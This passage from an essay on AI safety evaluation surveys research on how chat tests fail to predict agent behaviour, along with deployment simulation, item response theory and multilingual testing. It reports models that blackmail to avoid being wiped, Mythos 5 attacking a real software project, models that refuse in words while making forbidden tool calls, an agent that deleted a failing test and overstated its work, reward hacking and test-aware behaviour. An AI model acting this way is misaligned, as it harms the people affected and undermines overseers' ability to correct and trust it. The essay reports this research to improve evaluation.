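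Developers could use only proxies. They could remove abuse images from the training data, check that the model refused written requests, and test whether it would sexualise pictures of adults. A model can combine things it learned separately, so a developer who finds no abuse imagery in the training data still doesn't know what the model can produce.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed to change this through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material, extreme pornography, and intimate images made without consent. The Foundation had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material so far that year, up from 199 in 2024.

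The proposal would make measurement easier, but permission to test only helps developers who want to know the results. It would not make reluctant developers test, which is why the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory. The permission would also cover only testers chosen by ministers, so independent researchers without authorisation would face the same risk as before.

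### Grok's edited photographs

Within two months, a scandal provided evidence on whether unmeasured harm was the main problem. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

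The difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for most of this, because a tester needed only one photograph of a consenting adult, a one-sentence request and a glance at the result. xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had recognised the harm. It also had a public warning in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool, on a setting called "spicy", produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

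The company's response also suggests that it had a choice. In early January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. Several days later, after governments had threatened action and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tried Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

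On this evidence, xAI knew about the harm and permitted it, at least for adults. A commercial motive, or a view inside the company that such pictures were not serious harm, explains this better than ignorance does. Outsiders don't know what xAI tested before it released the feature, so they can't say whether anyone there had estimated how often people would misuse it.

Legal risk might explain only the failure to prevent images of children, which xAI could not safely have tested for directly. But a block on undressing any real person would have covered children too, and xAI could have tested that block lawfully with adult volunteers.

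## Whether tests in chat format predict how agents act

Besides writing offensive replies, Grok edited people's photographs and posted the results. A test in chat format covers only what the model writes, but agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, for example to search a database or send an email.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model would give patients' records to someone with no right to see them. A tester can ask the model whether it would, or pose as such a person in a chat, request the records and see whether the model refuses. To observe the model acting, though, the tester has to connect it to a mock database, make the same request and record which queries it runs.

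### The questionnaire as a streetlight

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a scenario in a few sentences and ask the model to judge it or choose what to do. One benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum presented the argument in a talk titled *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. Questionnaires are easy to set up, need little computing and produce answers that are easy to grade. But they test the model on its own, while the system most able to do harm is an agent built around it.

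Anyone who applies questionnaire results to agents assumes that a model's answers match what it would do inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the problem with two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it works inside an AI company and has found an email saying that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow. The model is told it could secretly copy itself and must say whether it would.

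The agent would instead receive a mix of unsorted material. Colleagues are arranging lunch, someone has opened the fire safety policy, and a cheerful email mentions tomorrow's upgrade among other news. A folder contains instructions for updating the company's models. The agent would have to work out for itself that the upgrade threatens the model and that the model could copy itself. It could then act through a series of small steps that each look harmless. It would see the result of every step and could change its plan. Unlike a questionnaire, the scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan ahead.

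Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. Some of it shows that agents can do more, but not that they behave worse. For example, they cite a study in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about dates and times, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. Their better evidence comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak.

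They don't reject questionnaires altogether. A good one may be valid for a narrow risk that arises in chat, such as a model giving dangerous advice. A developer could also try to validate a questionnaire for agents by giving it to models trained to have a particular fault. If the questionnaire didn't identify those models, its good results for other models would mean little.

### What models report about themselves

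Questionnaires that ask what a model would do also assume that it can predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

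Across all the evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. It was slightly higher, at 0.28, when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general". The predictions seem to reflect some general information about how AI systems behave, but little that is specific to the model making them. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

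Other studies find similar gaps. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described their typical behaviour by choosing from a list. In 96.4% of their answers, they said they openly admitted mistakes, but they did so only 22.9% of the time in actual tasks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that even models' ratings of their own wordiness didn't reliably predict how many words they wrote.

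A model can also give the right answer when asked and still act against it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation.

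Observing a model in substitute scenarios can be a worse guide to its behaviour than asking it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar also generated such scenarios and recorded what the models did in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests was only 0.14 on average, lower than when the models saw the exact questions and predicted their own answers. The correlation was much higher (0.56) for agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes a seriously harmful action to pursue its goals.

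### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They made requests that the models should have refused, and most of these requests used jailbreaks. One program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another looked for a refusal in the final reply. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, yet it had queried the clinical database and exported a document.

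All six models sometimes refused in words while making a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the total, even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the models to check that an action was authorised before using any tool. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

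Some of these cases are milder than they sound. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained none of the personal data that Cartagena and Teixeira had planted in the tools, so the model may have looked up the records, which was still forbidden, and then declined to share them.

Models also differ in how readily they use tools. Without the safety instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs where the models did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This comparison may be unfair to Claude, since leaving the tools alone is often the right response to a harmful request. In one run where Claude did use them, it identified a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it, but then decided to "let the access controls handle"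 the matter and requested four secret credentials.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared what models did with the same harmful request in chat and with tools. They used 384 sets of matched requests and five open models. For each model they report R, the share of requests it refused in chat, and a, the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The unsafe rate for the requests that the model hadn't refused in chat, b, follows from the overall rate:

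overall unsafe rate = R × a + (1 − R) × b

| Model | Refused in chat (R) | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (a) | Unsafe call after no chat refusal (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The value of a would be zero if a refusal in chat guaranteed safe action, and equal to b if it had no predictive value. All five models fall in between. A chat refusal by Llama roughly halved the risk of an unsafe call, while one by Qwen3 made little difference. Command R rarely used tools, which makes it look safest, but every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

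The wording of the requests changed along with the format, because the versions with tools named the tools to use. This could have nudged the models into using them. Cartagena and Teixeira checked for this by sometimes describing only the goal, and five of their six models made forbidden tool calls about as often either way.

Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of the five models, having tools available weakened the internal signal associated with refusing. The signal helped predict failures in all five. Given one safe run and one unsafe run, the unsafe one had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore only partly explains the failures.

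Tests like these needn't be expensive, so cost is a poor reason to have no agent tests at all. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, with more than 17,000 runs, cost about $120 in fees. Their mock tools returned prepared data, and a program graded each call without a human or model grader. They had to build the tools and rules, but others can reuse them. Agent tests become very expensive when the tasks are long, as METR's are, but testing whether a refusal in chat carries over to a single tool call costs little more than a chat test.

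### Safety training made of chats

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the same argument about training. Preference data mostly consists of short text exchanges, and developers hope the model will also behave well inside a scaffold, which it rarely had to use during safety training.

A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined misalignment that arises from reward hacking. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young summarise it, standard RLHF on a misaligned model produced good behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. A developer who had tested that model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young caution that nobody yet knows how large the difference between chat and agent behaviour usually is, or how it varies with the amount of training.

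Anthropic later investigated the causes of a related failure in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In one scenario, an agent reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

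The "vast majority" of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chats without tool use. Nearly all the exercises designed specifically to make the model harmless were also chats. Kutasov and colleagues write that this was enough when people mainly used the models to chat, but not for agents.

They now mainly blame the misbehaviour on the gap in safety training. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. They also considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, or whether the model had picked it up while learning other skills. But further training with rewards reduced the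 misbehaviour, which it probably wouldn't have done if the rewards had been the cause.

### Advice that changed the adviser

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model on agent dilemmas. They generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI could achieve a strong goal by acting unethically, and trained the model on the responses in which it didn't act unethically. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

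They then generated examples from the same kind of scenarios, in which the AI still declined to misbehave but also explained its ethical reasoning. They used instructions to elicit these explanations and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%.

Their best dataset instead consisted of chats in which a user with a reasonable goal asked for advice on whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to achieve it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wanted to let automatic defences act more freely without human approval. The model advised the user and took no action itself. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why.

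| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the agent tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Agent dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Agent dilemmas with ethical reasoning added | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice chats | about 1% |
| Advice chats without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice chats matched the largest set of agent dilemmas with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million. They also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on the agent dilemmas improved scores on the original tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a model's faults harder to detect without removing most of them. They had already seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests after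 training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

These results rule out the simplest version of the argument about format, because chat data can improve an agent's behaviour and data that closely resembles an agent test can do little good. The last two rows of the table are especially strong evidence, since both datasets consisted of advice chats and had almost no effect without the rewrite.

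Format still had some influence. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises about harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, yet its performance on the agent tests improved slightly faster. Because the tools and the new system prompts were added together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

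The advice chats were also closer to the tests than their format suggests. To generate them, Kutasov and colleagues gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The chats and the tests therefore raised the same moral question of whether a good goal justifies breaking rules or escaping oversight. The experiment shows that what a model learns from chats can carry over to its actions, but it does not show that general lessons in good conduct will prevent faults nobody had in mind.

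One such fault is reward hacking, the source of the misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in exercises that reward it. Most of their experiments also used older, smaller models, and they can't rule out failures in situations they didn't test. Their success is still notable, given that Anthropic's interpretability team thinks alignment training often generalises poorly.

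For developers, the convenience of chat is therefore less of a problem in training than in testing. Anthropic could write its best training data as chats, which are easy to produce. But Kutasov and colleagues had to test the models as agents to learn that the earlier chats had failed and to find out which of the new ones worked.

### The tested model and the product

Even researchers who use chat tests may not be testing the system that people chat with. They usually send their questions through a company's API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. Someone who visits the ChatGPT website gets the same model with OpenAI's system prompt, moderation and other features added, often including web search.

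Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, the test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through the API and three times through the ChatGPT website, first without web search and then with it. The table gives the share of correct answers:

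| | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| Website, no search | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| API with search | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Website with search | 75.9% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as eight percentage points. On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the website without search but lower with it. A company that tested the model through the API without search would have overestimated its score on the website with search by about four points on SafetyBench and six on BBQ.

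Some of the variation comes from the model answering differently each time. Without search, two answers to the same SafetyBench question disagreed 4.3% of the time when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the website, and 10.3% when one came from each. Whether an answer came from the API or the website made a difference, but asking the website twice produced nearly as much disagreement. Most benchmark results come from a single run, which can't show this variation.

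The sources differed much more than the answers. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the API's replies and the website's. A tester who checked the API's sources would learn very little about what ChatGPT's users were reading. Encarnación and colleagues didn't assess whether either set of sources was better.

They also argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. They have little evidence on how often that happens, because the model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 responses. Both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, few of which would test a safeguard. The audit also covered one model over one week, and used the website without logging in, so it missed any effects of personalisation. It is better evidence that the API can be a poor stand-in for the product than of how unsafe the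 product is.

Encarnación and colleagues' work shows why researchers prefer the API. A short script could collect the API's answers, whereas the website required automated browsers, rotating network addresses and deliberate delays between questions. They conclude that "What is measurable determines what becomes evaluated", though they didn't test this across the field. OpenAI could have compared the API's answers with the website's without any of those obstacles.

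## Making neglected areas cheaper to measure

If researchers avoid some areas because they are hard to measure, easier methods should bring some of them back. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an ambitious attempt to provide one. The company's method, Deployment Simulation, takes users' old conversations with ChatGPT, which outside researchers don't have, and turns them into tests of a new model.

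### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply.
2. The new model, which the company has not yet released, writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
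4. A grading model counts how often each known fault occurs, and these rates become the forecast.
5. After release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

In an ordinary safety test, someone has to think of a fault and write prompts that might cause it, but here users have already written the prompts. Once OpenAI has built the system, wider coverage takes more computing rather than more people. Researchers also don't have to make the conversations look real. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the examples from traditional evaluations.

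Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what the model did in use. Across this and earlier GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The table gives four of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

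| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's usual alternative to the simulation is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rates of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

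Over all 20 faults, the method was no better at forecasting GPT-5.4's rates than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. It helped mainly where rates changed a lot, beating that assumption for 8 of 11 such faults. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute this miss mostly to differences between the simulated system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. They revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

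The audit for new faults has a short track record. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

### What a sample of traffic leaves dark

A random sample covers each language in proportion to its share of traffic. If N is the number of conversations in the sample, s the language's share and q the chance of a fault in each conversation, then:

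expected number of faults = N × s × q

Suppose a language accounts for 0.01% of traffic and a fault occurs in one in a thousand of its conversations. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would contain about 130 in that language, and there is about an 88% chance that none of them would show the fault.

The problem won't show up in the overall rates either. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in other languages and 1,000 times per 100,000 in this one, the overall rate rises from 10 to about 10.1. Nobody would notice such a small increase, because forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5.

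OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For those, it still relies on red teaming and targeted tests, such as the ones it wrote after its long-running model misbehaved. A fault that occurs only in the small language would have to affect one in 20 messages in that language to reach the threshold.

Researchers can also reduce the computing needed by choosing which conversations to sample. To be fairly sure of seeing the one-in-a-thousand fault in a language with 0.01% of the traffic, they need about 3,000 conversations in that language. A random sample would have to include 30 million conversations to supply them, but a company with enough users could pick out the 3,000 directly. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for catastrophic failures, sampling more heavily where they are likely and then correcting for the bias. The same approach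 would work for languages if someone at the company decided that one with so little traffic deserved the effort.

Traffic is also a poor guide to need. People whom ChatGPT serves badly in their own language may switch to English or give up, leaving even fewer conversations in that language in the sample.

For technical reasons, Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with attached files from their main study, which presumably removed most photographs. They left out business accounts, API traffic, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well. The main results therefore cover mostly text and chat, the settings that researchers already test most.

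The method handles long conversations better. A replayed conversation can already be many turns long, so researchers can test the fortieth reply without inventing the earlier turns, though they can't see how the user would have responded to that reply.

### Agents and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder because an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. GPT-5.5 then continued from the same points in those sessions.

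The model playing the tools imitated them poorly until the researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a third model which of two sessions was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without this extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. As a further check, they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

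This makes one kind of agent test much cheaper for a company with detailed records of its employees' coding. It would be harder to do for a hospital agent, because the AI company may have no copy of the records the agent consulted.

Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method by trying it with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gathered the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

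WildChat gives outsiders a rough estimate of everyday faults at little cost, but it is much less useful for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most connected with agents as for the others. About two-thirds of the chats they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect misalignment. Withholding this reasoning raised the average error for those faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though errors roughly tripled for models that hid their uncertainty.

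Researchers can now study real programming sessions with agents in a public collection called SWE-chat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. It used a language model to grade them for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of Transluce's. The two sets differed in their users, models and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. A rate from one group of programmers may not apply to another, let alone to people who use agents for other work.

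### Agents that did worse in tests

Cheap tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they tested made good decisions less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

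A correct description of the test's purpose shifted an agent's score substantially in one direction, and a false description shifted it in the other. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, so simply knowing about the test doesn't seem to cause the gap between tests and real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use. The test situations may also have been harder than the real ones, because nobody can match the two exactly.

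The usual worry, that models behave better when they think they are being tested, still holds for some models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

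Developers can't apply a standard correction to their test scores, because the error can make them too high or too low. They have to measure it for each model, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic mostly doesn't report it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Measuring the error also requires data from real use for comparison, and there may be too little of it in a language with few speakers.

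### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Researchers can also save money by dropping questions that tell them little. Examiners of people have long done this with item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates candidates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a team that includes two researchers from UK AISI, applied it to eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 usable questions and up to 192 models. In their model, the chance that a language model gives the safe answer is:

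P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall tendency to answer safely on that benchmark, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The amount the question reveals about θ is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about 25 times as much information about the model's ability as one that distinguishes ability equally well but that the model has a 99% chance of answering correctly. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of that ability after every answer and picks the question that would be most informative given the new estimate. About ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost of running them by 97% to 99%.

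The eight benchmarks also overlapped. Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Another test of the same kind would probably add little, which is a reason to spend the money on something else.

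The factors may partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks were graded, rather than in how the tested models behaved. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group, text matching was used for both in the context group, and other trained programs graded both in the truthfulness group.

### Where the savings would go

Adaptive testing makes an existing test cheaper to run and grade, but someone still has to write the questions and calibrate them by collecting answers from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest their methods could help expand testing in low-resource languages, but each new setting would need its own calibration.

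Suppose native speakers graded replies to a Hausa version of HarmBench, which has 296 usable questions, and calibrating a 10-question short test required replies from 100 models. The graders would have to read 29,600 replies before they could use the short test. It would then spare them 286 replies per model, so it would save work overall only after they had tested more than 100 further models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect developers to use short tests throughout training, and small laboratories and auditors to test more models. That would be useful, but it means running existing benchmarks more often. Every question in the study was a single prompt with a capped reply, and a shortened benchmark can't cover anything the original left out. Cheaper tests alone may not move effort to neglected areas, just as many human genes remained unstudied even after research became easier.

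Deployment Simulation is more promising in one respect. Once the system exists, replaying 3,000 conversations in Hausa takes about as much computing as replaying 3,000 in English, and nobody has to write the prompts. The remaining obstacle is grading the replies.

### Translation and grading by machine

Machine translation and model graders could extend English tests to many languages at once, but both tend to work worst in the languages where they would save the most labour.

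Translated prompts are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. If a model responds to a clumsy translation with usable instructions for causing harm, the fault is real, but if it refuses or writes nonsense, the translation may have softened or garbled the request. Removing bad translations leaves much less material, as Marx and Dunaiski found with their long attacks.

Models that write or grade test material make mistakes even in English. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies wrong labels in the safety part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers. GPT-4o wrote many of the answers marked as better. One question is why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer marked as better invents a slang meaning from hip-hop culture, while the one marked as worse points out that the question makes no sense.

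Checking one grader against another may not expose such errors. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. When they switched to a different OpenAI model, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97). But two judges from the same company can share a bias, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may favour OpenAI's models.

In low-resource languages the measured errors are much larger, as the earlier results for Tamil and Hausa showed. If h is the true share of harmful replies, c the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

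measured rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f

The automated judge agreed with people on 69.4% of Hausa replies. If it is wrong equally often about harmful and harmless replies, it flags 69.4% of the harmful ones (c) and 30.6% of the harmless ones (f). A model that gives harmful replies 5% of the time would then appear to do so 33% of the time, and a model that gives them four times as often, 20% of the time, would appear to do so only 38% of the time.

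Detecting rare faults requires a far more accurate grader than detecting common ones. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, and the fault occurs once in 200,000 replies, the grader will raise about 20 false alarms for every real case.

The checks in Deployment Simulation might not reveal a bad grader, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. A grader that missed every harmful reply in Hausa would find none before or after release, so the forecast would look perfect. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they warn that these may be imperfect, and they don't report accuracy by language.

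Native speakers can correct for a weak grader without reading every reply. They grade a sample to estimate c and f, and researchers then work backwards:

h = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

For the Hausa judge, c − f is 0.388. The correction therefore multiplies sampling error in the measured rate by about 2.6, so researchers would need nearly seven times as many replies for the same precision. A machine can grade the extra replies cheaply. But to estimate c, the native speakers have to find enough harmful replies, and if only 1% are harmful, they would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100.

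## Changing what researchers and companies are rewarded or required to measure

Cheaper translation and grading help people who already want to test models in Hausa, but they don't give anyone else a reason to start. In the earlier comparison of two researchers, a Hausa result took five times as long as an English one but earned the same credit. To make the two equally attractive, someone would have to give the Hausa result five times the credit, pay for the extra weeks or require the work.

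### Conferences and funders

Yong and colleagues suggest three changes to ACL conferences. The easiest is to publish information that organisers already collect. Authors can list the languages they studied when they submit a paper through the submission website OpenReview, but the organisers keep the answers private, so Yong and colleagues had to work out the languages by hand for their survey. If the answers were public, anyone could repeat the count every year with little effort.

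Better records wouldn't change what an author gains from a paper, and authors could fill in the field with little work. Someone who ran 300 machine-translated prompts could list Hausa, and so could someone who spent a year working with native speakers. The field would be more informative if authors also had to state how many prompts they used in each language and who wrote them.

The other two proposals would change the rewards. Organisers could open special tracks for multilingual safety, or run shared tasks, where they publish a dataset and invite teams to work on it. Yong and colleagues believe these incentives would help but report no trial of either.

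In the earlier example, a special track wouldn't be enough by itself. If it doubled a Hausa paper's chance of acceptance, the researcher's expected credit would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a week, still well below the 0.5 for English. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers can't do more than quadruple that chance, which would raise the credit to only 0.4. A shared task would instead reduce the work each team has to do, because the organisers pay for translation and grading once and every team benefits. If that cut the time needed for a Hausa result from ten weeks to three, the expected credit would rise to 0.33 a week, or 0.67 with the special track as well. However, everyone would then be studying the same Hausa prompts, and a fault the organisers hadn't thought of would stay hidden.

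Funders can pay for the extra weeks directly. A grant that covers a researcher's salary whatever the result resembles the fixed wage that works best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when an important part of a job can't be measured. A prize rewards only success, but its rules can encourage people to explore. In the gem-hunting experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, pointing out a decent option no longer discouraged exploration when only the first person to choose a mountain could earn anything from it. A funder could copy this by paying only the first team to find a new kind of failure. Researchers would then bear all the risk, though, and a small team of native speakers may be the least able to bear it.

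Public bodies can gather native speakers for a short event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore's media and technology regulator. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. This is good evidence that such an event can find faults, but it doesn't show that anyone kept testing in those languages afterwards.

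### Governments test agents in nine languages

Governments can also do the neglected testing themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run a series of joint tests. The second, described in the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), examined whether results change with the language. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

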